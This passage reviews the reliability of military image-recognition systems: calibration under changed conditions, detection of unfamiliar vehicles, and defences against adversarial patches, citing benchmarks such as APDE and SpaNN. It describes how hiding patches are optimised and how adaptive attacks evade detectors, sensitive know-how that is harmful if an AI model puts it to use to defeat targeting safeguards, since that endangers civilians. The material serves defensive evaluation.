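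Conformal prediction can fail severely when conditions change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a COVID-19 case study that used tabular data, not images. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of prediction sets would contain the true answer. Actual coverage ranged from 84% to nearly 100% in validation, and from 12% to 100% after conditions changed.

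*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a change in the mix of classes is enough to break the guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the average and not to each class. If 990 of 1,000 vehicles are trucks and 10 are launchers, the prediction sets could omit the true label for every launcher and still include it for 90% of all vehicles. At a base where most vehicles are launchers, the same system would then produce mostly wrong sets.

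### Measurements under changed conditions

According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that dropout sampling, deep ensembles and a related method became much less well calibrated when conditions changed. More recent work has measured this effect on images closer to those that military systems use.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on four collections of satellite and aerial images, with artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images the models were right 84% of the time, with an average calibration error of about 0.04. At the middle level of cloud they were right 34% of the time, and the error was about 0.35. These figures imply that average confidence fell from about 84% to at most about 69%, while accuracy fell by 50 points.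 Motion blur did much less damage than cloud, and sensor noise did more.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per collection, did not help. For the models pretrained on satellite and aerial images, calibration error at the middle cloud level was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles reduced the error somewhat, but it remained large. Replacing the last layer with a more cautious statistical model roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

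Under thick cloud, low confidence stopped identifying the errors, which is the most worrying result for a referral system. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but this gain shrank towards zero as the clouds thickened. The clouds were synthetic and the models classified whole scenes, so the exact numbers may not carry over to vehicles under real cloud.

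Evidence on object detectors is more mixed. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on street scenes from clear days and tested them in other conditions. At night, all five lost between 50% and 63% of their score on a standard accuracy measure. Their calibration errors differed enormously, as these three show:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
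|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

YOLO11m was slightly better calibrated at night than in clear daylight, which shows that overconfidence is not inevitable. But it found only 36% of the people at night, compared with 55% by day, and its calibration error does not count the people it missed. That error is an average, and it may also look too low if it includes many boxes with confidence near zero, because nearly all of those boxes are wrong and their low scores are therefore accurate. DETR was already inaccurate in clear weather, so its poor calibration may come from the training settings rather than its design.

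Recalibration can also work better on detectors than it did on the satellite models. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a flexible curve from confidence to accuracy. It cut a detector's calibration error on foggy street scenes from 18.5 to 10.0 points, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. An average error of 10 points is still large for a system that has to distinguish 85% from 95%.

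*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that several strong models that combine optical and radar images tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas, even though radar passes through clouds. The paper's own model stayed close to calibrated, so better designs may help.

In radar images, a higher viewing angle shortens the shadows that targets cast, as *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) points out, and this can change how a target looks to the model. Collecting real images of every target from every angle is so expensive that developers often train models on simulated ones, according to *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025).

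A small change in viewing angle may be manageable. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) trained a network on radar images of military targets from the public MSTAR collection. The training images were taken looking down at 15 degrees, and the test images at 17 or 30 degrees. Temperature scaling was the most consistent of the standard calibration methods they compared, while isotonic regression helped little or made calibration worse. They describe the shift as relatively modest, and it was smaller than the Air Force's change from an oblique to a near-vertical view.

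Confidence can fall too low when objects appear smaller. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, studied detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. In ground-level photographs, one detector's average confidence was 52% on large objects and 18% on small ones, and both groups were right more often than their scores implied. Replacing a specific query such as "a dog" with "an object" also lowered average confidence, from 40% to 19% on the same images. If the size effect also holds in aerial images, a drone that climbs could send reviewers many correct detections simply because the vehicles look smaller.

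Switching to a new sensor can cause a failure that overall accuracy doesn't show. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained models on satellite radar images with a resolution of about 20 meters and tested them on images with a resolution of about 1.5 meters. One model was right 64% of the time, but it labeled almost every ship as cargo and recognized none of the tankers or fishing boats.

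The same study removed one type of ship from training and checked whether uncertainty was higher on that type. Dropout sampling performed almost exactly at chance, which may be largely because the experimenters applied dropout only to a small classifier on top of a fixed network. Ordinary confidence scores were erratic. When tankers were left out of training on the sharper images, even the best model tended to be more confident about tankers than about familiar ships.

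### Whether large vision models have narrowed the gap

On ordinary photographs, confidence scores probably have fallen when conditions changed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and on changed versions of it. The newer models were underconfident on the original collection. On a freshly collected set of similar photographs, their calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' error rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer models improved partly because the changed conditions raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, which offset their initial underconfidence.

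Recalibrating such a model on familiar images can remove this safety margin. Under the most severe image corruption, one newer model's calibration error was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without recalibration.

The newer models' advantage also depended on what the images showed. After Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again grew as image quality fell. The researchers suggest that the models were robust on web photographs because they had been pretrained on vast numbers of similar images. If so, military users would be less likely to see the same robustness, because they have few images of enemy launchers from unusual angles.

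Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Models adapted from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration further. The networks in these ensembles were trained separately, whereas those in the ensembles that Lehmann and colleagues tested shared everything but the last layer, so their predictions could differ less.

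In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, models pretrained on satellite and aerial images had higher average calibration error than general-purpose models under every type and level of corruption. Their internal features changed less when the image got worse, so the last layer had little basis for lowering its confidence. The link between stable features and overconfidence is only a correlation, however, and one model with similarly stable features was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differed in size and design. Lehmann and colleagues left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, so it is still unclear whether retraining the whole network would make its confidence fall on cloudy images.

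## Detecting unfamiliar objects and scenes

A perception model's confidence score only compares the classes in its training data, so a model trained on launchers, trucks and tanks may label a bulldozer "launcher" with 94% confidence. Many anomaly detectors therefore use scores meant to measure how far an input lies from the training data.

### Changed conditions and new classes

An input can be unfamiliar because the conditions have changed, which researchers call a covariate shift, or because the object belongs to a new class, which they call a semantic shift. For example, "tank" is still the correct label for a tank covered in snow, but a model trained without bulldozers has no correct label for a bulldozer. Ideally, the model would recognize the snowy tank and the anomaly detector would flag only the bulldozer.

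Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that making a model robust to changes in conditions can conflict with detecting those changes. Engineers try to build models whose outputs stay the same when the lighting or position changes. The better they succeed, the less those outputs reveal about such changes.

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested four methods that let a model update itself in new conditions, including some designed to also reject unknown classes. The methods struggled to adapt and reject unknown classes at the same time, and the models updated on some images of those classes. A model adapting to snow could therefore also learn to treat a new vehicle as a familiar one.

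### How the scores work

The simplest anomaly score, known as the maximum softmax method, is 1 minus the model's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that this score can be useful even when the confidence values themselves are misleading. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave real digits higher confidence, so the score still separated the two fairly well.

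The energy score uses the raw scores z, before softmax turns them into percentages:

E(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Raw scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for tank give 94% confidence and an energy of −4.1. Raw scores of 10, 7 and 6 differ by the same amounts, so they give the same confidence, but their energy is −10.1. Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of familiar images, so the image at −4.1 is more likely to be unfamiliar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one had almost equal confidence, 100% and 99%, but energies of −11.2 and −7.1. The method fails if an unfamiliar image produces large raw scores, which glare might cause.

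Other methods use features, the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's features f with the average μ_c of each known class and keeps the smallest result:

D²(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 4 among launchers. An image 4 units from the launcher average in the first feature has a squared distance of 16, but the same difference in the second feature gives a squared distance of only 1, because launchers often vary that much in the second feature.

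Nearest-neighbor scoring measures an image's distance from individual training images, so it does not assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average. Launchers with raised tubes might form one cluster and launchers with lowered tubes another. An unfamiliar vehicle could fall between them, close to the launcher average but far from every launcher in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each image's list of features to length 1 and uses the distance to the k-th closest training image as the anomaly score.

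An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Its reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the original and the rebuilt image, serves as the anomaly score. An autoencoder trained on empty roads should rebuild a road well and a launcher badly. But if it has learned to rebuild edges and boxes in general, it may rebuild the launcher well too, and the score will stay low.

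Developers can also use example outliers during training, a method called outlier exposure. They penalize the model for favoring any class on an outlier, in addition to the usual penalty for mislabeling known objects. A model with three classes learns to give each one a probability of about 33% when it sees an outlier. Liu and colleagues tested this with small web photographs, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Outlier exposure reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the confidence score accepted from 51% to 9%. A version of the training designed for energy scores reduced the energy score's share from 33% to 3%.

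The weakness of this energy training is that it depends on the choice of example outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that its ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from those examples, so it isn't guaranteed to catch objects unlike them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as example outliers. It caught bottles and cans but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. They also found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy under changed conditions by more than 10%. A model trained this way might flag more bulldozers as unfamiliar but recognize fewer tanks in snow.

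### What a high AUROC can hide

Researchers usually summarize an anomaly detector's performance with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

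A deployed detector has to use one threshold, so a more practical measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Testers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of normal inputs it also flags. The table assumes that normal and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | False alarms per 9,990 normal inputs |
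|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | about 4,330 |
| 0.95 | 25% | about 2,480 |
| 0.99 | 5% | about 500 |
| 0.996 | 2% | about 200 |

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 could flag a quarter of all normal detections. The invented detector in the running example, with its 2% false-alarm rate, would need an AUROC of about 0.996. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are, which greatly affects alarm precision when attacks are rare.

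Real scores don't follow bell curves, and small differences in AUROC can accompany large practical differences. When Liu and colleagues replaced the confidence score with energy, without outlier exposure, average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, but the share of unfamiliar images let through fell from 51% to 33%. Like many researchers, they call a missed unfamiliar image a "false positive" because they treat familiar images as the positive class. Anyone comparing published false-positive rates has to check which convention the researchers used.

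### Tests on military vehicles and ships

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) tested unknown-vehicle detection on DSIAC, a public military dataset of visible and thermal images of eight vehicle types. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, trained on five randomly chosen types and treated the other three as unknown. Their method adds a separate yes-or-no detector for each known class. If the main classifier picks "T-72 tank", the T-72 detector checks the choice, and the method labels the vehicle "unknown" if the detector's score is below 0.9. The table gives the AUROC of this method and of the plain confidence score.

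| Distance | Visible, confidence | Visible, per-class detector | Thermal, confidence | Thermal, per-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| 2 km | 0.894 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| 3 km | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.875 |

Distance mattered more than the choice of method. At 3 km the new method led by about 2 points, but its results varied by 7 to 9 points between runs. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 would flag about half of the known vehicles when set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. The experimenters cropped the images to individual vehicles beforehand, so the tests do not cover vehicles that a perception model fails to find.

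*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (2025) used the infrared part of the same dataset. SCOUR leaves the main classifier unchanged and trains a second network on the same known vehicles. It multiplies the two networks' scores and rejects the vehicle as unknown if the highest product is too low. With seven known and four unknown types, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. A more modern network design classified known vehicles slightly more accurately, at 84% instead of 83%, but was worse at rejecting unknown ones, with an AUROC of 0.82.

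The result also depended on which vehicles were unknown. SCOUR's AUROC was 0.87 when the known vehicles were wheeled and the unknown ones were tracked, but 0.79 when the groups were swapped. Three competing methods scored between 0.45 and 0.80 on the two tests.

The same problem is more extreme in radar images. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten vehicle types in the MSTAR radar collection and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect the other five. The AUROC was 0.91, but it fell to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, when they swapped the known and unknown types. With thresholds set from the training data, the detector caught 80% of unknown vehicles before the swap and 9% after it. Their own method, which scores differences between pairs of feature lists, was less sensitive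 to the swap, but its AUROC still fell from 0.87 to 0.63.

A detection rate measured on one set of unknown objects may therefore poorly predict the rate on another. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that this is hard to fix because developers have no representative sample of everything a model might meet outside its training data. They can measure a false-alarm rate on normal data and compare detectors on test sets, but they cannot state an absolute detection rate for unknown inputs.

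Training on more varied outliers may help. In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) trained radar target recognizers with a large, diverse set of outliers, altered to be as difficult as possible for the network. This nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline in some important settings. In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) added yes-or-no detectors to a classifier that separates ships from clutter in satellite photographs, so that an operator would know when to believe the classifier. The detectors identified unknown images better than OpenMax, an older method that estimates the probability of an "unknown" class from distances to class averages.

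Some radar researchers treat the target itself as the anomaly. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, trained an autoencoder only on echoes from the sea and electronic noise, so a boat should produce a high reconstruction error. They set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. In simulations with irregular sea echoes, the autoencoder detected weaker targets than standard adaptive detectors could. On two real recordings, it did worse than the best standard method until the researchers normalized the data using echoes from neighboring areas. Combining both detectors then worked best, detecting targets up to 2 decibels weaker than the best standard method could. A 1% rate is still high for a radar that checks many places at once. Testing each of the 96 distance cells in these recordings once would produce about one false alarm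 per sweep.

This design does not need examples of every possible boat, but it detects any departure from normal sea echoes. It cannot tell whether a boat is hostile or of a new type.

### Three hard cases

A known tank covered in unfamiliar mud still has a correct label, so an alarm is useful only if the mud makes the model mislabel it. In a comparable case from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), doubling the brightness of small photographs reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged every brightened image would reject about four correct labels for each wrong one. If mud has a similar effect, adding muddy tanks to the training data is probably better than referring every muddy tank to an analyst.

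Whether a new variant of a known launcher counts as a new class depends on how the developers defined the classes. The old label is still correct if the class is "launcher", but wrong if each model has its own class, perhaps because their ranges differ. The image is the same in both cases, so no score computed from it can determine which definition applies.

Even when the developers want an alarm, the variant may not trigger one. Training pushes a network to learn the features that separate its known classes, so it may not learn those that separate old launchers from new ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A launcher with a longer missile tube could be as hard to separate from the old model.

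A civilian truck that resembles a military one is the most dangerous of these cases, because failing to flag it could contribute to an attack on civilians. If the training data contained both kinds of truck, the model may give the two labels similar probabilities, and the system can refer the case to a human because confidence is low. If the data contained only military trucks, the model may confidently label the civilian truck as military and give it a low anomaly score.

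Some training sets don't distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged civilian cars and buses with military trucks and tanks into one "vehicle" class so that models trained on civilian images could be tested on military ones. This is reasonable for finding vehicles, but it gives an anomaly detector no basis for flagging a civilian truck, which is an ordinary member of the class.

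### Unfamiliarity, error and danger

Li and colleagues object to using a classifier to detect what it was never trained on. Feature distances measure whether the network's internal response is unusual, and confidence measures whether the network can choose a label, but neither measures whether the input comes from outside the training data. Larger models and ensembles do not remove the problem. Even when the researchers trained a separate classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, which a real detector could not do, the error with the largest model was more than 5%.

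That result shows that these scores are limited, but they can still be useful. A more serious problem for a referral system is that unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, US Navy and Air Force researchers trained networks on simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. They applied nearest-neighbor scoring with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. The table gives the range across four networks.

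| Test images | Flagged | Labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detectors flagged many more of the clean simulated images than of the real images from similar angles, although the networks labeled the simulated ones more accurately. A reviewer checking the flagged simulated images would mostly have confirmed correct labels. The flags were still useful on real images from similar angles, where all four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones.

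Guérin and colleagues show that even perfect novelty detection would miss errors. If a perception model mislabels 500 of 10,000 familiar objects, a perfect novelty detector flags none of the 500 errors, because the objects are all familiar. In most of their tests with new classes, such a detector would have missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It would have missed larger shares when they changed the conditions or manipulated the images.

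They therefore propose judging a detector by how many of the model's errors it catches and how many correct labels it rejects. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses this approach for camera-based aircraft landing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) suggests building such a detector by checking whether the network has found the features its answer normally depends on, and discarding the answer if it has not. For a launcher, those features might be the tubes and the chassis. This check could catch a confident label based on the wrong part of the image, but it might miss a good decoy, which would also have tubes and a chassis.

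Judging detectors by how well they catch labeling errors is a better test for a system that has to decide which labels to trust. But the test requires correctly labeled images from the system's operating conditions, and those images will still not include the next unknown vehicle. The test should also weight each error by the harm it could cause, because labeling a bus as a launcher could get its passengers killed.

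A detector designed only to catch errors can also be less useful to intelligence analysts. If a new launcher variant appears and the perception model correctly labels it a "launcher", the detector should raise no alarm, although an analyst would want to know that the enemy has a new weapon.

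## Detecting adversarial patches and camouflage

The anomaly detectors described so far look for anything unlike the training data. Researchers have also built detectors specifically for adversarial patches, which are printed or painted patterns that an attacker computes to make a perception model miss or misclassify an object. A pattern strong enough to fool a network often differs measurably from ordinary surfaces.

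### What a patch does and the traces it leaves

Many perception models give each candidate box an objectness score, the model's confidence that the box contains any object. The model typically reports only boxes that score at least 0.5. A hiding patch pushes a real object's score below that threshold, while an appearing patch makes the model report an object that isn't there.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed hiding patches for cars by minimizing

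L(P) = S_max + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

P is the pattern and S_max is the highest objectness score in the image. NPS penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce, and TV penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. The attacker's software repeatedly adjusts the pattern to lower L, while randomly rotating, rescaling and brightening the patch so that it works from other angles and in other light.

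Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, digitally added a similar patch to the roofs of cars filmed from above. An undefended model's average score on the cars fell from 0.83 to 0.14. Since a hidden car has no box to check, patch detectors usually search the whole image. They look for traces such as these:

- Sharp local texture: neighboring pixels differ more than they do on most ordinary surfaces.
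- High entropy: the pixel values in the region are unusually varied. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels at each brightness level. A roof of one uniform brightness has an entropy of 0 bits, and a region where 256 levels are equally common has 8.
- Large internal features: a small patch has to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the object, so it often causes unusually strong responses inside the network.
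- Poor reconstruction: a generative model that has learned to rebuild clean images tends to rebuild a patch badly.

An attacker can weaken some of these traces. The TV penalty in the formula above already makes the patch smoother.

### Finding a patch and masking it

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defenses against patches, five of which show the main approaches.

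Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for areas where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel. The original version smooths those areas and passes the image to the perception model. Most current patches are already fairly smooth, so more smoothing does not remove them. Zheng and colleagues therefore masked the areas instead.

Jedi slides a window across the image and computes the entropy at each position. It keeps the areas above a threshold, discards any that are scattered, and uses an autoencoder to complete the likely shape of the patch. It then fills that shape with a blend of the surrounding pixels, working inward from the edge.

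SAC, short for Segment and Complete, trains a network to identify the pixels that belong to a patch, then removes them. NAPGuard adapts an ordinary object detector to find only patches and draw rectangles around them. Its training emphasizes the fine detail typical of patches, and a filter suppresses natural features before detection.

NutNet divides the image into blocks and tries to rebuild each one with an autoencoder. The autoencoder is trained to be bad at rebuilding anything except clean images. NutNet then covers the badly rebuilt blocks in gray.

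All five defenses in the benchmark alter the suspicious area and let the perception model continue. What fills the area matters little, according to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Black worked somewhat better than gray, and painting in a plausible background gave mixed results.

Masking is useful on a drone when there is no time to consult a person. But if the software masks a patch without raising an alarm, analysts will not learn that the enemy is using patches.

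### The APDE benchmark

Zheng and colleagues built a test collection called Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE). They used 13 attack methods against 11 perception models to produce 94 patches, then applied each patch to 1,000 photographs to make 94,000 images. The attacker had full knowledge of the perception model but, in the main test, did not try to evade the defense.

The main test used pedestrians wearing patches meant to hide them from the perception model. The table gives average precision, which is 100 if the model finds every person and ranks no false box above a real one. The worst case is the lowest score for any combination of attack and perception model.

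| Defense | Clean images | Patched, average | Patched, worst case | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
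| Z-Mask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s |

PAD looks for regions that differ from their surroundings and uses a general-purpose segmentation model to outline them. Adyolo adds a "patch" class to a perception model, Z-Mask looks for unusually strong internal features, and DIFFender uses an image-generating diffusion model. The other two of the 11 are certified defenses, which offer a mathematically proven guarantee that covers only patches within set limits. In a separate test, they scored about 70, while PAD and NutNet stayed above 80.

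The three best defenses recovered roughly three quarters of the precision lost to the patches. NutNet is the most practical of them because it can process about 14 images a second. One machine running PAD would need about 83 hours to check one image for each of the 10,000 daily detections in the running example.

The scores on clean images measure whether the model still finds the people, not how often the defense raises a false alarm. A defense could mask a harmless bush in every photograph and still get a perfect score. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard barely lowered these scores, whereas NutNet and LGS tended to mistake background for patches.

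Patches that looked like ordinary pictures were harder to defend against. Adding NAPGuard raised average precision by only 3 points, from 71 to 74, against a patch that resembled a Pomeranian, but by 43 points against T-SEA, a stronger attack with a less natural-looking patch. Zheng and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches are harder because they come from a different distribution than the defenses' training patches. Earlier researchers had attributed the difficulty to a lack of fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and the others.

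Retraining on APDE supports this explanation. It raised the average precision of three learned defenses by an average of 15 points. Against one patch absent from the retraining data, SAC improved from 4 to 71, but Adyolo improved only from 18 to 22. More varied training examples can therefore help against new patches, but not reliably.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) found that detectors using features from VGG16, an older image network, recognized patches from training almost perfectly. But detectors using features from a vision transformer, a newer design, did better on patches that were absent from training. A developer who chose a detector by its score on known patches could therefore pick one that does worse on new patches.

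The benchmark also included appearing patches, which make a detector report pedestrians who aren't there. PAD and NutNet eliminated these false pedestrians on all six perception models. Adyolo gave no protection and usually made matters slightly worse, because it still labeled the patch as a person. A military attacker could use an appearing patch as a flat, cheap decoy, so a defense that stops only patches that hide objects would be incomplete.

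For the physical tests, the researchers printed 30 patches and took 540 pictures with a phone, at distances of 3 to 9 meters and in five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. The defenses did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch directly. Defenses that did well on digital images generally did well here too, but PAD did worse than many others because it sometimes mistook people for patches and masked them.

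### Locating a patch and protecting the model

The defense that locates patches most accurately may not protect a perception model best, although many developers judge defenses by this accuracy. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap between each defense's mask and the real patch as the ratio of shared to total area. NAPGuard scored far higher than the other defenses and NutNet was only average, but NutNet protected the perception models best. Against the Pomeranian patch, NAPGuard's overlap was 35% and NutNet's was 13%, but average precision was 81 with NutNet and 74 with NAPGuard.

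Covering only part of a patch lowers the overlap score but is probably often enough to break the pattern. Masking harmless wall also lowers the score but does little to stop the model from finding a person. PAD masked large areas of background and still gave good protection.

A model can miss a person even when the defense locates the patch well. Larger patches were easier to locate, but the defenses protected the models less well against them, probably because masking a large patch hides much of the body. Adversarial clothes are an extreme case, since masking the whole pattern would leave little more than the head and hands visible.

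A system that refers cases to people needs another measure. The reviewer needs to know whether the image contains a patch, and a rough location is usually enough. How often the alarm is right matters most, and neither overlap nor average precision measures that.

### When the attacker knows the defense

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense and designs the patch to defeat both it and the perception model. SAC was easy to bypass. LGS was also vulnerable because the attacker could add a stronger penalty for sharp texture. Jedi and Z-Mask were harder to bypass because when the attacker suppressed high entropy or strong internal features, the patch also had less effect on the perception model.

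PAD remained largely effective, but this is limited evidence of its robustness because a better-designed attack might do more damage. The researchers could not compute directly how each pixel affected PAD's output, so they made the patch blend in with its surroundings instead. Similarly, DIFFender was relatively resistant because randomness in its diffusion model makes an attack hard to optimize.

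### Raising an alarm for one patch or several

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes a detector that raises an alarm instead of masking parts of the image. Many earlier detectors assume a single patch, or use one fixed threshold to decide which parts of an image are suspicious. An attacker can evade the first kind by adding a second patch, and the second kind by keeping the pattern just below the threshold.

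SpaNN adds the responses of the perception model's first layer together into a single map. It marks every point whose response exceeds a threshold, and repeats this for 20 thresholds from 0% to 95% of the maximum response. At each threshold, it groups neighboring marked points into clusters and records the number of marked points, the number of clusters, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that distance varies. A small network then classifies the image as containing a patch or not, based on how these four quantities change as the threshold rises.

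The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs, for attacks that succeeded in changing the label.

| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |

Themis covers one suspicious area at a time and raises an alarm if the model's answer changes. If there are several patches, covering one may not change the answer because the others still fool the model.

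On pedestrian photographs, which are closer to military use, SpaNN was 90% accurate with one patch and 95% with two. It was about as accurate on patches that failed to fool the model, whereas Jedi did little better than guessing on them. The version of Jedi in this test raised an alarm only if masking changed the model's output, so it could not detect most failed attacks. Detecting failed attacks is valuable in war because it can reveal the enemy's method before it works.

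These accuracy figures come from test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. In such a set, 90% accuracy could mean an 82% detection rate with a 2% false-alarm rate, or a 95% detection rate with a 15% false-alarm rate. A surveillance network that is rarely attacked would produce far more false alarms in the second case.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also computed patches to evade SpaNN. As they gave evasion more weight, the patches' success rate at fooling the perception model fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. SpaNN's main limitation is that it needs retraining for each new setting. A version trained without patches reached 99% accuracy on one pedestrian collection, but at most 85% on a more varied set of photographs with a single patch.

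### What DARPA built and handed over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on these attacks through a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD. The program page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists four public products:

- Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defenses
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a set of photographs of physical patches
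- a Google repository of sample defenses for self-study.

Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, which has only 1,011 images, lowered its average precision against an unfamiliar patch from 52 to 44, according to the APDE supplement.

Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, which reports his remarks, doesn't name any weapon or surveillance system that uses the tools. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending.

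One known successor is HEART, a selection of tools from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for the Pentagon's AI testing program. It is useful for measuring how vulnerable a model is before use, but it is not evidence that any fielded system checks for patches during operations.

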